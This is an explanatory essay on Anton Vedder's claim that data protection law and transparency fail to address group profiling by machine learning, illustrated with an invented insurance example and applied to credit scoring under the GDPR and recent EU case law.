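# Anton Vedder on why data protection and transparency fall short for machine learning

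## Vedder's claim and where it came from

Machine learning on big data uses algorithms that learn from very large datasets to find patterns in them. Insurers, lenders, advertisers and governments use these patterns to sort people into groups and treat the groups differently. Two familiar responses to the worries this raises are data protection law, which regulates what organisations may do with information about identifiable people, and transparency duties, which require organisations to disclose how they handle data. Anton Vedder, a professor of IT law at KU Leuven in Belgium, thinks both leave a large part of the problem unaddressed.

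In the four-page paper *Why data protection and transparency are not enough when facing social problems*, Vedder (2018) argues that data protection law is too narrow in scope. The data that enter a learning system and the results that leave it need not be personal data in the legal sense, so the law may not apply. They need not even be about people, but they can still affect people in questionable ways. Vedder accepts that opacity is a basic obstacle, but he thinks that transparency only lets the discussion begin. Someone still has to notice that a practice is wrong, say what is wrong with it and decide what to do. That requires ethical or legal standards, which transparency does not supply.

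Vedder does not want to scrap data protection or transparency. He accepts that data protection law may solve the problems he describes where it applies, but he focuses on the cases where it does not apply.

Vedder came to law from ethics. He wrote a thesis on freedom at Utrecht University in 1995, and by 1998 he was working as an ethicist in the law faculty at Tilburg. His directory page on researchportal.be, *Anton Vedder*, lists him as a member of KU Leuven's Centre for IT & IP Law from July 2014 and includes many projects on health data and medical devices.

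Vedder's 2018 chapter appears in *Being Profiled: Cogitas Ergo Sum*, a collection of short essays for the tenth anniversary of the book *Profiling the European Citizen*. In the new collection's introduction, *Introitus*, Hildebrandt (2018) recalls that the older book brought computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists together to write about profiling and reply to one another. In four pages, Vedder states his position and gives one invented example. He refers readers to older papers for much of the reasoning, including a 2017 article on accountability that he wrote with Laurens Naudts.

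### How a dataset yields a group profile

A health insurer might have a table with one row for each customer and columns for postcode, age, number of children and medical bills. FIDIS's *Descriptive analysis and inventory of profiling practices*, a study by a European research network, divides the work on such a table into steps. Staff collect the data, put them in order and link all the records that belong to one customer. An algorithm then searches the result for regularities, the simplest of which have the form "A occurs in 93% of the cases in which B occurs". Someone interprets the regularities, and the insurer acts on them, for instance by changing whom it accepts.

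In traditional social research, the investigator starts with a hypothesis and tests it against the data. In data mining, the hypothesis can instead come from the data. Data mining's users care mostly about whether a pattern predicts well, which it can do without any causal link between the things it connects. During training, a learning system compares its cost estimates for past customers with their actual costs and adjusts its internal settings to reduce the error. It can then estimate the costs of an applicant whose bills it has never processed. Mühlhoff's *Predictive Privacy* (2022) describes this kind of prediction as a comparison between data on one person's behaviour and data on many other people, who may all be anonymous.

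The organisation often gets a group profile from this, a set of characteristics that it attributes to a category of people. Vedder (1998), in *Het einde van de individualiteit?* ("The end of individuality?"), likens a group profile to a sentence. The subject names a group, such as the breadwinners in one postcode area, and the predicate adds something about them, such as that they buy more than two bottles of wine a week on average. Vedder calls an average like this a non-distributive characteristic, because a breadwinner who never drinks has it only as a member of the group.

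The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the European Union since May 2018, protects people when others process their personal data. Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, called the data subject. Most of the duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A controller needs a legal ground to process the data, must inform data subjects about the processing, and must let them see their data and correct mistakes. Truly anonymous information lies outside the regulation. The insurer's row about one customer is personal data. A life insurer can also act on the sentence about wine, but that sentence is not personal data because nobody can trace it to a particular breadwinner.

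Johnston (2020) criticises the same threshold, but her concern is unnamed individuals rather than the groups Vedder focuses on. In *Individuation*, she argues that an organisation can harm people by singling them out in a crowd and tracking or targeting them, even if it never learns who they are.

In 2018 Vedder gives no example of data that do not concern people at all, so the boldest part of his first claim is the least developed. Van Wel and Royakkers (2004), in *Ethical issues in web data mining*, had noted that mining technical data on cars, or data on animals, can also raise ethical questions, but they set such cases aside. Vedder's 1998 article comes close to giving an example with Dutch insurers, which had long based some premiums on the burglary and theft figures of whole regions. Those figures describe places but affect what residents pay.

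### Health insurers and categorical privacy

Vedder examined the problem through the case of Dutch health insurance. In the 1990s about 60% of the Dutch population had social health insurance, and the government was pushing the organisations that ran it towards the market. They could now form alliances with private companies selling supplementary, life and disability cover, or set up such companies themselves. According to Vedder's *Privatization, Information Technology and Privacy* (1997), they also discovered that their files were very valuable. The files held addresses, birth dates, numbers of children, employers and the medical care each person had received.

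Privacy law forbade them to use these records for marketing as long as the records pointed to identifiable people. But they could strip out the names and compute the health prospects of a street or a postcode. An insurer could then mail attractive offers to the residents of healthy streets, or turn down applicants from an unhealthy postcode without giving a reason. (As far as Vedder knew, nobody had yet gone as far as the refusals.)

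He proposed the term categorial privacy, which he later also spelled "categorical", for what was wrong here. The word had already appeared in the title of a Dutch article he published in 1996, and the 1997 paper defined it. In May 1998 Tilburg University held a seminar on categorial privacy, profiling and data mining in the Dutch town of Zeist. *Knowledge Discovery in Databases and De-Individualization* (1998), presented at a London School of Economics conference that December, gave a short version of the argument.

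Later writers cite the version of the claim in Vedder (1999), *KDD*, an article in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. KDD stands for "knowledge discovery in databases", a common name for data mining in the 1990s. Mühlhoff (2023), in *Predictive privacy*, counts Vedder among those who had already called for new approaches to data protection.

Many of the problems in the 1999 article amount to what Vedder calls deindividualization, a tendency to judge and treat people by the characteristics of a group instead of by their own characteristics and merits. He expected the production and use of group profiles to encourage it. Mainstream morality and moral theory take the individual as their starting point, and Vedder warned that data mining might one day undermine this individualism if nobody could say clearly what the problem was.

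People have always generalised about groups, and Vedder conceded in 1998 that his objections apply in some degree to every generalisation and that group profiles closely resemble stereotypes. But he thought the scale and level of detail had changed. Insurers who once worked with clusters of three or four provinces could now profile a single postcode area, with more kinds of data and greater accuracy. They could also hide a revealing criterion behind a trivial one, such as the type of car an applicant owns. Greater accuracy is an odd reason for concern, because a more accurate profile should misjudge fewer people. The hidden criterion is a better one, because an applicant can hardly dispute a stereotype she cannot recognise.

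Practitioners replied more boldly that profiling treats customers more individually than before. Van Wel and Royakkers found this argument in the literature and in interviews with twenty professionals who mined web data for business. They answered that it depends on how the personalisation works. A shop that tailors its pages to a visitor's cluster is still treating the visitor as a member of that cluster.

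Existing privacy rules could not cover the problem, according to the 1999 article, because both the law and ethical theory defined "personal data" too narrowly. The European directive of 1995, which the GDPR later replaced, gave people rights to see and correct data about themselves and to object to their processing. According to the 1997 paper, these rights assume that the data stay personal from collection to final result, so they no longer apply once an organisation has aggregated and anonymised the data.

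Lawyers could dispute this. Van Wel and Royakkers agreed that a group profile is not itself personal data, but reported that some people regarded applying a profile as processing personal data, and that the debate was still open. By 2018 Vedder had taken much the same view, that a profile of this sort comes under data protection law as soon as someone applies it to a demonstrable individual. His view concedes a good deal, but it still leaves data protection law not covering the profile itself, or uses such as the mailing to a healthy street, where the insurer need not consider anyone in particular.

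Vedder's first remedy was categorical privacy. The 1997 definition covers information that meets two conditions. First, the information came originally from the personal sphere of individuals, although statistical processing has since linked it to a group instead of to named people. Second, disclosing it is likely to harm the group's members in the way that similar information about one named person would harm that person. The average health of a street's residents qualifies, because a resident can lose an insurance policy over a bad average just as they can over a bad medical file.

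Vedder argued against giving the group itself a right to privacy, because collective rights suit communities that can take decisions or appoint someone to speak for them. People grouped by postcode, for example, mostly do not know that they form a group, feel no special loyalty to one another and have no organisation. Categorical privacy therefore protects the individual members. Mittelstadt (2017), in *From individual to group privacy in big data analytics*, argued instead that groups assembled by algorithms have a privacy interest of their own, alongside the rights of individuals. Vedder's objection still seems to apply, since somebody has to assert that interest for people who do not know that their group exists.

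Requiring consent does not solve the problem either. If a resident withholds her data, the insurer can still profile her street. The profile will be slightly less reliable, and the insurer may still apply it to everyone on the street, including her.

### Beyond privacy

According to van Wel and Royakkers, the philosopher Herman Tavani objected that extending privacy in this way might force ethicists to invent a new category of privacy for every new technology. Vedder had already partly answered this objection in 1998, when he wrote that he was not particularly attached to the term and that it mattered more to agree on a wider understanding of privacy. His answer addresses the concern about multiplying labels, but not the suspicion, which he shared, that much of the problem does not belong under privacy.

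In his 1999 article, Vedder questioned the dominance of privacy in debates on information technology and called for other principles beside it. His Dutch article from 1998 suggests that he meant norms of social justice. One concerns the level of provision that every citizen should be able to reach. Another is equality of opportunity, and Vedder asked whether it is acceptable to exclude people in advance because of a trait that others wrongly ascribe to them. His 2000 chapter on medical data has "the need for normative principles other than privacy rules" in its title. Van Wel and Royakkers quote the chapter's description of privacy as "a servant of many master values". If that is right, a rule that protects only privacy will miss some harms to the values it serves.

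Vedder's view of transparency also dates from 1998. He wrote that because individual control and correction could not prevent group profiling, organisations first had to make the production and use of profiles visible. Until they did, no one could debate whether, for example, to allow risk profiles for epidemiology but forbid them for commerce, or whether to ban making certain profiles altogether.

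Vedder does not use the term "categorical privacy" in the 2018 chapter, and he does not explain why. His earlier definitions suggest that he left it out because the concept, which had already widened the idea of privacy, would have needed widening again. It covered information that came from the personal sphere of individuals, but he was now considering data that need not concern people at all. In 1998 he had also tied it to groups that are relatively easy to identify, whereas the groups that machine learning picks out may be hard to define or recognise in practice.

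The chapter instead proposes a regulatory regime that holds the parties that control the processing accountable for its possible effects on people. The values this regime would have to weigh still include privacy and data protection, along with justice, individuality, fair access to information and a right not to know.

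## Harm from group profiles: the owner of an Opel Corsa and a terrier

In his 2018 chapter, Vedder imagines a woman called Mary who owns a red Opel Corsa and a Jack Russell terrier. A learning system searches a large dataset and finds that people who own both have, on average, a relatively high risk of a particular incurable, fatal disease. Nobody knows why, and it may be a coincidence. Mary shares the raised risk because she belongs to the group, although she may be in excellent health.

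In his 1998 article, Vedder used the type of car alone as the trivial question that hides an insurer's real criterion. Adding the terrier produces a group that nobody would think of without a computer.

### Distributive and non-distributive characteristics

A characteristic is distributive if each member of a group has it in his or her own right, and non-distributive if it applies to people only as members of the group, like the average wine purchases in Vedder's postcode example. Vedder's 1998 article illustrates both kinds with the staff of one supermarket. If every employee received a loyalty bonus of 250 guilders last year, the bonus is distributive, because one can check it for each employee without looking at the others. If the staff run a raised risk of lung disease, the risk is non-distributive. The wording doesn't always show which kind a characteristic is, so one usually has to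 examine the members. For example, "The breadwinners in this postcode earn more than those in the next one" is distributive only if each of them earns more than any breadwinner in the next postcode.

Vedder gives no figures for Mary's group, so these are invented. Suppose 10,000 people own both a red Corsa and a Jack Russell, and 300 of them (3%) eventually get the disease, against 0.5% of the whole population. An insurer that pays out €100,000 per case should expect to pay €3,000 per owner, compared with €500 per person across the population, so it has a commercial reason to avoid the owners. But if it turns the whole group away to avoid those 300 claims, it also refuses 9,700 people who would never get the disease.

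Suppose Mary gives the dog away. She now belongs to the group of people who own a red Corsa but no terrier, of whom 0.6% fall ill, so the insurer's estimate for her drops from 3% to 0.6% although her body has not changed. The insurer could also have treated her as a non-smoking woman of forty, a group with a rate of, say, 0.2%. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) discusses this difficulty in insurance as the reference class problem. One person belongs to many groups, and each gives a different probability. Combining the groups helps only up to a point, because each added characteristic leaves fewer people to count, and a group defined by all of Mary's characteristics would contain only her.

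Vedder concludes that "Mary is at high risk" and "Mary is the healthiest person in the world" can both be true, depending on the perspective of whoever uses the information. Vedder's stronger claim from 1997, that people in a way "do not even exhibit in reality" the properties in such profiles, is harder to establish. Every owner may have the same 3% chance of falling ill, as in a lottery, or 300 owners may carry a hidden defect that makes the disease certain while the others have no chance of getting it. The insurer counts 300 cases either way. In the lottery case, Mary really does have a 3% risk, even if she is one of the 9,700 who never get the disease.

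Vedder also suggests telling the two kinds of characteristic apart by asking what happens when Mary leaves the group. After getting rid of the car or the dog, she would still count as high-risk if the characteristic is distributive, but might not if it is non-distributive.

This works when the link is a coincidence, but not when the car or the dog causes the disease. Suppose that something in the car had exposed Mary to a slow poison. Selling the car would not undo the exposure, so her risk would stay high and would count as distributive. But it is non-distributive under the 1998 definition, which puts every statement about chances and averages in that class. Or suppose that the terrier carried a parasite. Giving the dog away might then lower Mary's real risk as well as the insurer's estimate. So whether a characteristic is distributive is a separate question from whether the car or the dog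 causes the disease. Vedder was more careful in 1998, when he wrote only that people keep a distributive characteristic "in many cases" after leaving the group. The difference between a cause and a coincidence matters to Mary because only a cause would give her a reason to see a doctor.

### Four harms

Mary knows that she has a car and a dog, but she does not know that the combination puts her in a group. Often only the people who defined such a group, or who receive the results directly, can identify it. A woman whom an insurer refuses because of her sex can find other women with the same experience and complain with them, but Corsa owners with terriers cannot do this because they do not know that they have anything in common.

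People who own an Opel Corsa and a terrier are still one of the easier groups to recognise, because anyone can describe them in a phrase. Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, separates groups that people can understand, such as dog owners and video gamers, from groups that they cannot, which a system may form from mouse movements or the frequency of words in social media posts. It can therefore be harder for people to recognise their own group than Vedder's example suggests.

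Machine learning also harms people by creating endless new grounds for treating them unequally, and discrimination law does not list most of these grounds. Wachter reports that insurers in the Netherlands charge higher rates to people whose flats have certain combinations of numbers and letters, such as 4A. European Union directives protect people on listed grounds such as sex, ethnicity and age, and the EU's Court of Justice has been reluctant to add to them. It has refused to recognise obesity or chronic sickness as separate grounds, and it rejected a claim that combined age with sexual orientation. Wachter thinks it unrealistic to expect the court to add protection for dog owners. If most owners of Corsas and terriers were women, Mary might argue that the rule disadvantages women, but Wachter finds that such links to a protected group are rare in practice.

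Vedder and Naudts (2017), in *Accountability for the Use of Algorithms in a Big Data Environment*, therefore recommend a broad notion of "unfair differentiation" that would include unequal treatment the law does not yet cover. The term does not specify which differentiation is unfair, and Vedder admits in 2018 that this is difficult to see when the grounds differ from the traditional ones. He relies on an intuition that treating people badly merely because they belong to a category comes very close to discrimination.

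The next harm is to individuality, which Vedder regards as a fundamental value in its own right. An insurer that refuses Mary judges her by circumstances that seem random and have little to do with her as a person. In 1998 Vedder described this as the spread of brute bad luck and dumb good luck. Lenders refuse credit to people who always pay on time, because their group is known for paying late, while some bad payers benefit from belonging to a group with a good payment record.

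Vedder feared that group profiles would wrongly disadvantage more people than they wrongly favoured, because those who pass the first selection are often examined more closely. A sick man from a healthy group passes the first selection but then fails the medical examination. Mary is refused before the examination, so nobody discovers that she is healthy. If the insurer used the profile to decide whom to examine instead of whom to refuse, she would have a chance to show that she is healthy.

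Bad luck of this kind can also last, because organisations reuse profiles as data for further profiling, as Custers (2018) explains in *Profiling as inferred data*, an essay from the same collection as Vedder's. In his example, an insurer sets its premiums using a dataset of incomes to which a data broker has added credit scores. If the scores already depend on income, then income and any mistakes in the income figures affect the premium twice. Custers grants that reuse can fill gaps in a dataset and help to check it, but he warns that it can also amplify errors and biases, create self-fulfilling predictions and push people into categories that are hard to leave. Suppose that a broker records Mary as "high risk" and sells the record to a mortgage lender. The label can then remain even if she gives the dog away, because the lender doesn't know about the dog.

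Vedder's last harm requires no decision about Mary. She is interested in epidemiology and reads the finding about Corsas and terriers in her favourite journal. She owns both, and the news frightens her. Since predictive medical testing spread in the 1980s, patient law in many countries has given people a right not to know the unintended side-results of a test. Vedder asks, without answering, whether people need similar protection from the findings of data analysis, or whether society should treat such bad news as collateral damage.

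The comparison with patients is awkward, because a doctor knows whose result she has and can ask beforehand what the patient wants to hear. The journal's editors don't know that Mary exists. They could spare her only by withholding the finding from everyone, including researchers who might discover that the car is poisonous. A right not to know looks more workable against an organisation that has identified the members of a group and wants to write to them. Mary may also misread the finding. On the invented figures, 97% of people like her never get the disease.

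### Data about things

All four harms come from profiles of people. Vedder also makes a broader claim about data that do not concern people, and his article with Naudts names some examples, such as data about seeds, foods, medicine and the weather. Vedder and Naudts "strongly believe" that algorithms working only on such data can change societies, cultures and social practices, and so affect people's lives significantly. They set the matter aside without working out a case, because their argument about accountability is clearer for data on people.

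A seed company might train a system on soil, rainfall and yields, and then withdraw a variety that does poorly on average but well in one dry valley. The farmers there would lose their crop, although the company never held a record about any of them. Most of the four harms would be absent. Nobody would have judged the farmers or told them anything unwelcome about themselves, and their individuality would not be at stake. The remaining question is who bears the losses from a decision, which also arises when a company withdraws a seed without using a computer. Vedder is probably right that such data can affect people, but showing that machine learning creates a new kind of wrong in these cases requires a further argument.

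### Schauer's objection

Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar, rejects the idea that generalising about people is wrong in itself. His draft chapter *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001), written for his book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, starts from an accident in 1941, when a bus forced Betty Smith's car off the road in Winthrop, Massachusetts. She could not identify the bus, but she showed that only one company had a licence to run buses on that route. The court held that this evidence only made the company's guilt mathematically likely, and wanted direct evidence.

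Schauer doubts that direct evidence deserves this preference. The same court would probably have let a jury hear a witness who had lost her glasses and glimpsed the company's name through fog, although her evidence might well be less reliable. He also argues that direct evidence is itself a generalisation. A blind passenger who recognises a bus by its sound relies on most such sounds having come from buses before, and sight works in much the same way. Some decisions are more individual than others, but all involve generalising.

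This creates a problem for Vedder's contrast between Mary's risk as a member of the group and her excellent prognosis "in her own right". A doctor bases a prognosis on what happened to earlier patients with similar test results. The prognosis is a probability, so by Vedder's definition it is non-distributive too. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) applies Schauer's point to learning systems and suggests that complaints about generalisation may really be about generalising too imprecisely.

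Schauer defends only some profiles. In the Harvard News Office's article *Schauer* (2003), he accepts restrictions on pit bulls because he thinks the statistics show that the breed attacks more often, but he dismisses "Capricorns are self-confident" because that link is spurious. The finding about Corsas and terriers would also be spurious if it disappeared in fresh data. If it held up, Mary could not, on Schauer's argument, complain merely because the insurer had generalised.

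In the lecture slides *Profiling and Particularity*, Barocas (2019) places Vedder's non-distributive profiles beside Schauer's argument and asks how failing to treat someone as an individual can be objectionable if treating anyone as an individual is impossible. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen replies that treating someone as an individual means using all relevant information that is reasonably available, statistical or not. By that definition, an insurer that asks Mary about her car but never about her health would fail to treat her as an individual. But if the finding is sound, so would an insurer that examines her thoroughly and ignores the car and the dog, a result Vedder could hardly welcome.

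Vedder would have a better reply if he dropped the claim that generalising is itself wrong and objected instead to careless generalising where much is at stake. Cen and Raghavan (2022) develop this view in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*. They accept that every rule has exceptions and that rules are often tolerable anyway, but argue that a decision-maker should not presume that a rule fits a particular person, however accurate it is on average. The decision-maker should take care to rule out that the person is an exception, and should take more care when the possible harm is greater. They cite a 1976 decision in which the US Supreme Court struck down mandatory death sentences because a court must consider the individual offender before imposing so grave a penalty.

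On this view, a pet-food company may freely send Mary advertisements, but an insurer should look more closely before refusing her disability cover. Cen and Raghavan also argue that automated rules deserve more suspicion than human ones, because human decision-makers err in different ways and one may accept an applicant whom another overlooks. If every insurer buys the same software, all of them will refuse Mary. This fits Vedder's own answer in 1998 that computers had changed the scale of an old problem.

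*Uniqueness-Aware Feature Engineering for Representing Humans in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026) proposes one way to find the exceptions. Developers would first ask people which facts matter in their own case. Mary, for example, could point out that both her parents lived to ninety. Developers would then check how well the system's standard inputs cover those facts.

The drawback of this reply is that a more individual judgement needs more information about the individual. A medical examination intrudes on Mary far more than a question about her car. Barocas ends his slides by asking whether finer-grained statistical discrimination is always preferable, and for insurance there is a second reason to doubt it. If the insurer could predict the disease perfectly, it would accept the 9,700 healthy owners and refuse only the 300 who need the cover. It would have judged those 300 correctly,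 but they would be worse off than under a crude rule that accepted some of them.

So Vedder's case cannot rest on respect for individuality alone. In a 2022 handbook chapter, Hinsch argues that profiling is not wrong in itself, but that even a statistically correct profile can be unacceptable on grounds of fair procedure or substantive justice. Defending the 300 requires an argument from substantive justice. Vedder's norm of a basic level of provision for every citizen could supply one. One option he listed in 1998 was to stop selecting insurance applicants by health risk altogether. That would protect the sick owners as well as the healthy ones, though other customers would have to share the cost.

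### Wachter on artificial immutability

Wachter, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tries to explain why the law should protect groups like Mary's. She finds that the usual theories of discrimination do not fit these groups. Insurers do not despise terrier owners, who have no history of oppression, and it is often unclear which other group is treated better. But the result can be the same as in ordinary discrimination, because people can lose access to loans, jobs and other things they need to pursue their plans.

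Her explanation is that algorithms create characteristics that people in practice cannot change. She calls this artificial immutability and traces it to five sources:

- Opacity: people do not know which group they are in or what defines it.
- Vagueness: a bank says that online behaviour counts, but not which behaviour is good or how much it counts.
- Instability: the system keeps learning, so the criteria change before anyone can plan around them.
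- Involuntariness and invisibility: software records things such as eye movements, which people barely control or notice.
- Lack of a social concept: no word or idea exists for the group, so its members cannot attach any meaning to belonging to it.

Wachter agrees with Vedder that transparency is not enough, but she thinks the problem is a lack of control, whereas he thinks it is a lack of standards. People may be unable to act on what they learn. For example, knowing that software tracks your eye movements does not let you control them.

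Mary is a borderline case for this theory. As long as the insurer keeps its rule secret, she cannot do anything about it. Once she knows the rule, she can give the dog away, which would help at least until the system finds a new pattern. Wachter classes dog ownership as a choice, and says one must then ask whether people can be expected to give up their dogs.

Control also seems an odd test for insurance. Mary can escape the rule completely, but if the link with terriers is a coincidence, it was never a good reason to refuse her. A blood test may reveal something she cannot change but that bears directly on her health. Wachter allows for such cases by saying that whether the use of a characteristic is justified depends on the context, even when the characteristic is immutable. A court that adopted her theory would know which groups to look at more closely, but it would still need a separate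 standard for deciding when an insurer has treated them unfairly.

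## Credit scoring under the GDPR: where data protection and transparency stop

Credit scoring ought to suit data protection law better than most uses of machine learning, because it starts with records about borrowers and ends with a decision about a named applicant. That makes it a hard test for Vedder's argument. But scoring still relies on grouping people. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks scores that predict whether a consumer will repay a loan. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about one such score, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) described the assumption that an agency can predict a person's behaviour by assigning her to a group of people with comparable characteristics.

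In an invented case, an agency holds records on a million past borrowers. Its learning system finds that 8% of those who moved house twice within three years failed to repay, compared with 3% of all borrowers. Daniel has moved twice because his employer transferred him, and he has never missed a payment. His bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 6%.

In 2017, a year before the GDPR applied, Vedder and Naudts concluded that its duties could only partly make organisations accountable for such systems. An accountable organisation can explain and justify its decisions to someone entitled to ask.

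### The training data

The agency's table of past borrowers is personal data, so the GDPR applies to it in full. Article 30 requires the agency to keep a record of its processing, which the data protection authority may inspect. The record must list the purposes, the kinds of people and data involved, and the recipients. The agency could truthfully enter "borrowers, addresses, payment histories, to assess creditworthiness, for banks". The entry would not mention house moves, because the agency had not yet found the pattern.

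Article 35 also requires a controller to write an impact assessment before starting any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. This expressly includes extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions about them. The controller must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. If a high risk remains, the controller must consult the supervisory authority before the processing begins.

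Vedder and Naudts think this could be one of the stronger duties, but they doubt that controllers can map the risks beforehand, because learning systems produce unexpected results. These systems also sort people by design, so the assessor would have to judge which sorting is unfair before knowing how the system will sort them.

This objection is weaker for credit than for many other uses. An agency can run a finished model on old applications and count the applicants it would have refused, and Article 35 also calls for a review when the risk changes. But such a test cannot show how the score will be used later. Vedder and Naudts warned that a credit score might affect a person's other opportunities. In a case the CJEU decided in 2025, a mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a woman a contract because of her credit score.

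The agency may also replace the borrowers' names with codes, keep the key and send the table to a software company to work on. Lawyers call such data pseudonymised. The CJEU considered a transfer of this kind in *EDPS v SRB* (2025). The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had invited a bank's shareholders and creditors to comment, and then passed pseudonymised comments to a third party.

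The Court held that the comments related to their authors because they expressed personal opinions. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) adds that the duty to inform people about who will receive their data depends on the controller's position when it collects them. Whether the coded data are still personal after the transfer, however, depends on the circumstances, such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data*. The case arose under the regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR defines personal data identically.

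So the agency must tell its borrowers about the software company, even if the table is not personal data for that company. If the company may then use the table for its own products and cannot work out who the borrowers are, it could look for new patterns in their behaviour without having any obligations to them under the GDPR. At this stage, the later law supports Vedder's first claim more than it undermines it.

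### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. One amendment to the GDPR would have specified that data are not necessarily personal even if someone could use them to identify an individual. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the changes would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

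The member states agreed with the critics. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported in October 2026 that the Council, which represents their governments, had decided to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. Negotiations between the institutions cannot start until the European Parliament also has a position. In November a coalition of campaign groups was still urging legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights, according to LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026). In December the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament's talks had paused because its largest group, the EPP, was divided.

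The old definition therefore still applies in December 2026. The outcome of the dispute matters less for Vedder's argument than it might seem. The amendment concerns records like the coded table, which somebody can trace to a person. The bare finding about people who move house falls outside both the old definition and the proposed one, because nobody, including the agency, can trace it to any one borrower.

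### The profile, and people whose data nobody collected

Vedder and Naudts see the largest gap here, because the GDPR's duties do not cover this finding. The agency can sell it to a bank, and the bank can stop advertising its cheapest loans in districts with many short-term tenants. A resident who has never borrowed money then misses the offer, even though the agency never had a record about her. The right of access does not help her, because the bank holds no data about her. She cannot rely on Article 22 either, because nobody has made a decision about her in particular.

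Vedder and Naudts mention local advertising and job interviews. An employer who enters a candidate's details into a computer to compare them with a profile is processing her personal data. But an interviewer who has only read the profile and keeps it in mind may well fall outside the GDPR, which covers automated processing and filing systems.

Nadezhda Purtova, a legal scholar, thinks the law reaches much further than this. In *The law of everything* (2018), she points out how broad the words "relating to" are. Information can relate to a person because it is about her, because someone uses it to evaluate or influence her, or because its use is likely to affect her. Her example is Stratumseind, a street of bars in Eindhoven, the Netherlands, where a project collected sensor data to predict and reduce trouble. Even data about the weather there could count as personal data, because the project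 used it to understand and influence the people in the street. Purtova expects nearly all information to become personal data as such projects spread. On her reading, the law would cover some of Vedder's data about things.

The later case law supports half of this. Information is personal data only if it relates to a person and that person is identifiable. In *EDPS v SRB*, the Court read the first condition broadly, since an opinion relates to whoever holds it. On the second, it favoured the relative approach, under which the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB*, a 2026 case note, finds that the Court explicitly confirmed this approach. A bank that has the finding about people who move, but no list of them, would struggle to identify anyone.

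Purtova reads the definition of personal data broadly, but she sees that breadth as a problem. She thinks a law covering everything would impose demanding duties that nobody could meet or enforce, and she would rather stop making legal protection depend on whether data are personal. She and Vedder disagree about how much the definition covers, but neither thinks it picks out the right problems.

### The score as a decision

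When Daniel applies for a loan, the agency combines its finding with his address history to produce a score. That score is information about an identifiable man, so it falls under Vedder's 2018 concession that data protection law applies, and may help, once someone uses a group profile on an identifiable individual. A distributive profile, which describes a characteristic that every member of the group has, can sometimes be personal data even earlier. For example, if every borrower in a small village has missed a payment, the profile already reveals that each of them has. Vedder adds that people often apply a profile themselves after the automatic process has ended.

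That last remark matters for Article 22 of the GDPR, which the 2018 chapter leaves aside for brevity. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still express her point of view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

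Vedder and Naudts had several doubts about this right. Because of the word "solely", it might not apply if a human was involved in the process. Nobody had specified what counts as a significant effect beyond a few examples, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right also left individuals to judge one automated decision after another, which they have neither the time nor the knowledge to do. Staff who review a decision may also be reluctant to overrule a calculation that looks rational.

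SCHUFA's defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* shows how the first of these doubts can arise. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and wanted some of it erased. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

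The CJEU rejected this division of roles. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on the result in deciding about a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score almost always led banks to refuse consumer loans. On SCHUFA's reading, people would have got an explanation from neither company. The agency would not have owed them one because it took no decision, and the bank could not have given one because it did not know how the agency had reached the score.

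Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22. The ruling resolves much of the 2017 criticism. The agency no longer avoids Article 22 just because a bank employee is involved, if that employee nearly always follows the score. The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which a company can infringe even if no individual invokes it. Vedder and Naudts had treated it mainly as a right that each person must exercise for herself.

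Their objection still holds where a person contributes to the decision, or can be made to look as if they do. The Court did not say how strongly a bank must draw on a score for its ruling to apply. If Daniel's bank also considers his salary, his savings and a conversation with an adviser, it can argue that the score was only one consideration among several, even though the score may have tipped the balance against him.

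### What an explanation has to contain

Daniel will want to know why the bank refused him. Article 13 requires a controller to inform people when it collects data from them, Article 14 covers data obtained elsewhere, and Article 15 lets people ask for information. Article 12 requires the information to be in plain language. For automated decisions under Article 22, it must include the consequences and "meaningful information about the logic involved".

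Vedder and Naudts complained that the GDPR did not specify how much detail an explanation of an automated decision must include. It could require the mathematics of the algorithm or the substantive reasons for the decision. A bank might disclose its purpose and the categories of data it used without revealing which factor counted most.

They also doubted that a full account was always possible, because algorithms in large data environments are complex in two ways. Technical complexity lies in the system itself. Most people cannot read the code, and experts who can may still be unable to predict how the system will behave. Some systems rely on random numbers, and credit scoring may combine several models. A system may also use another's output, so Daniel's bank can explain its 6% threshold but not the agency's 8%.

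Contextual complexity arises from how people use a system. The 8% figure may lead to a higher interest rate at one bank and a refusal at another. Designers and buyers bring their own purposes, the data may contain old biases, and staff tend to assume that the computer is right. Reading the code would reveal little of this. Vedder and Naudts discuss commercial secrecy under the same heading, but note that it is a choice companies make rather than an intellectual difficulty. They think an organisation can at least disclose what it uses an algorithm for, even when nobody can fully explain the technical side.

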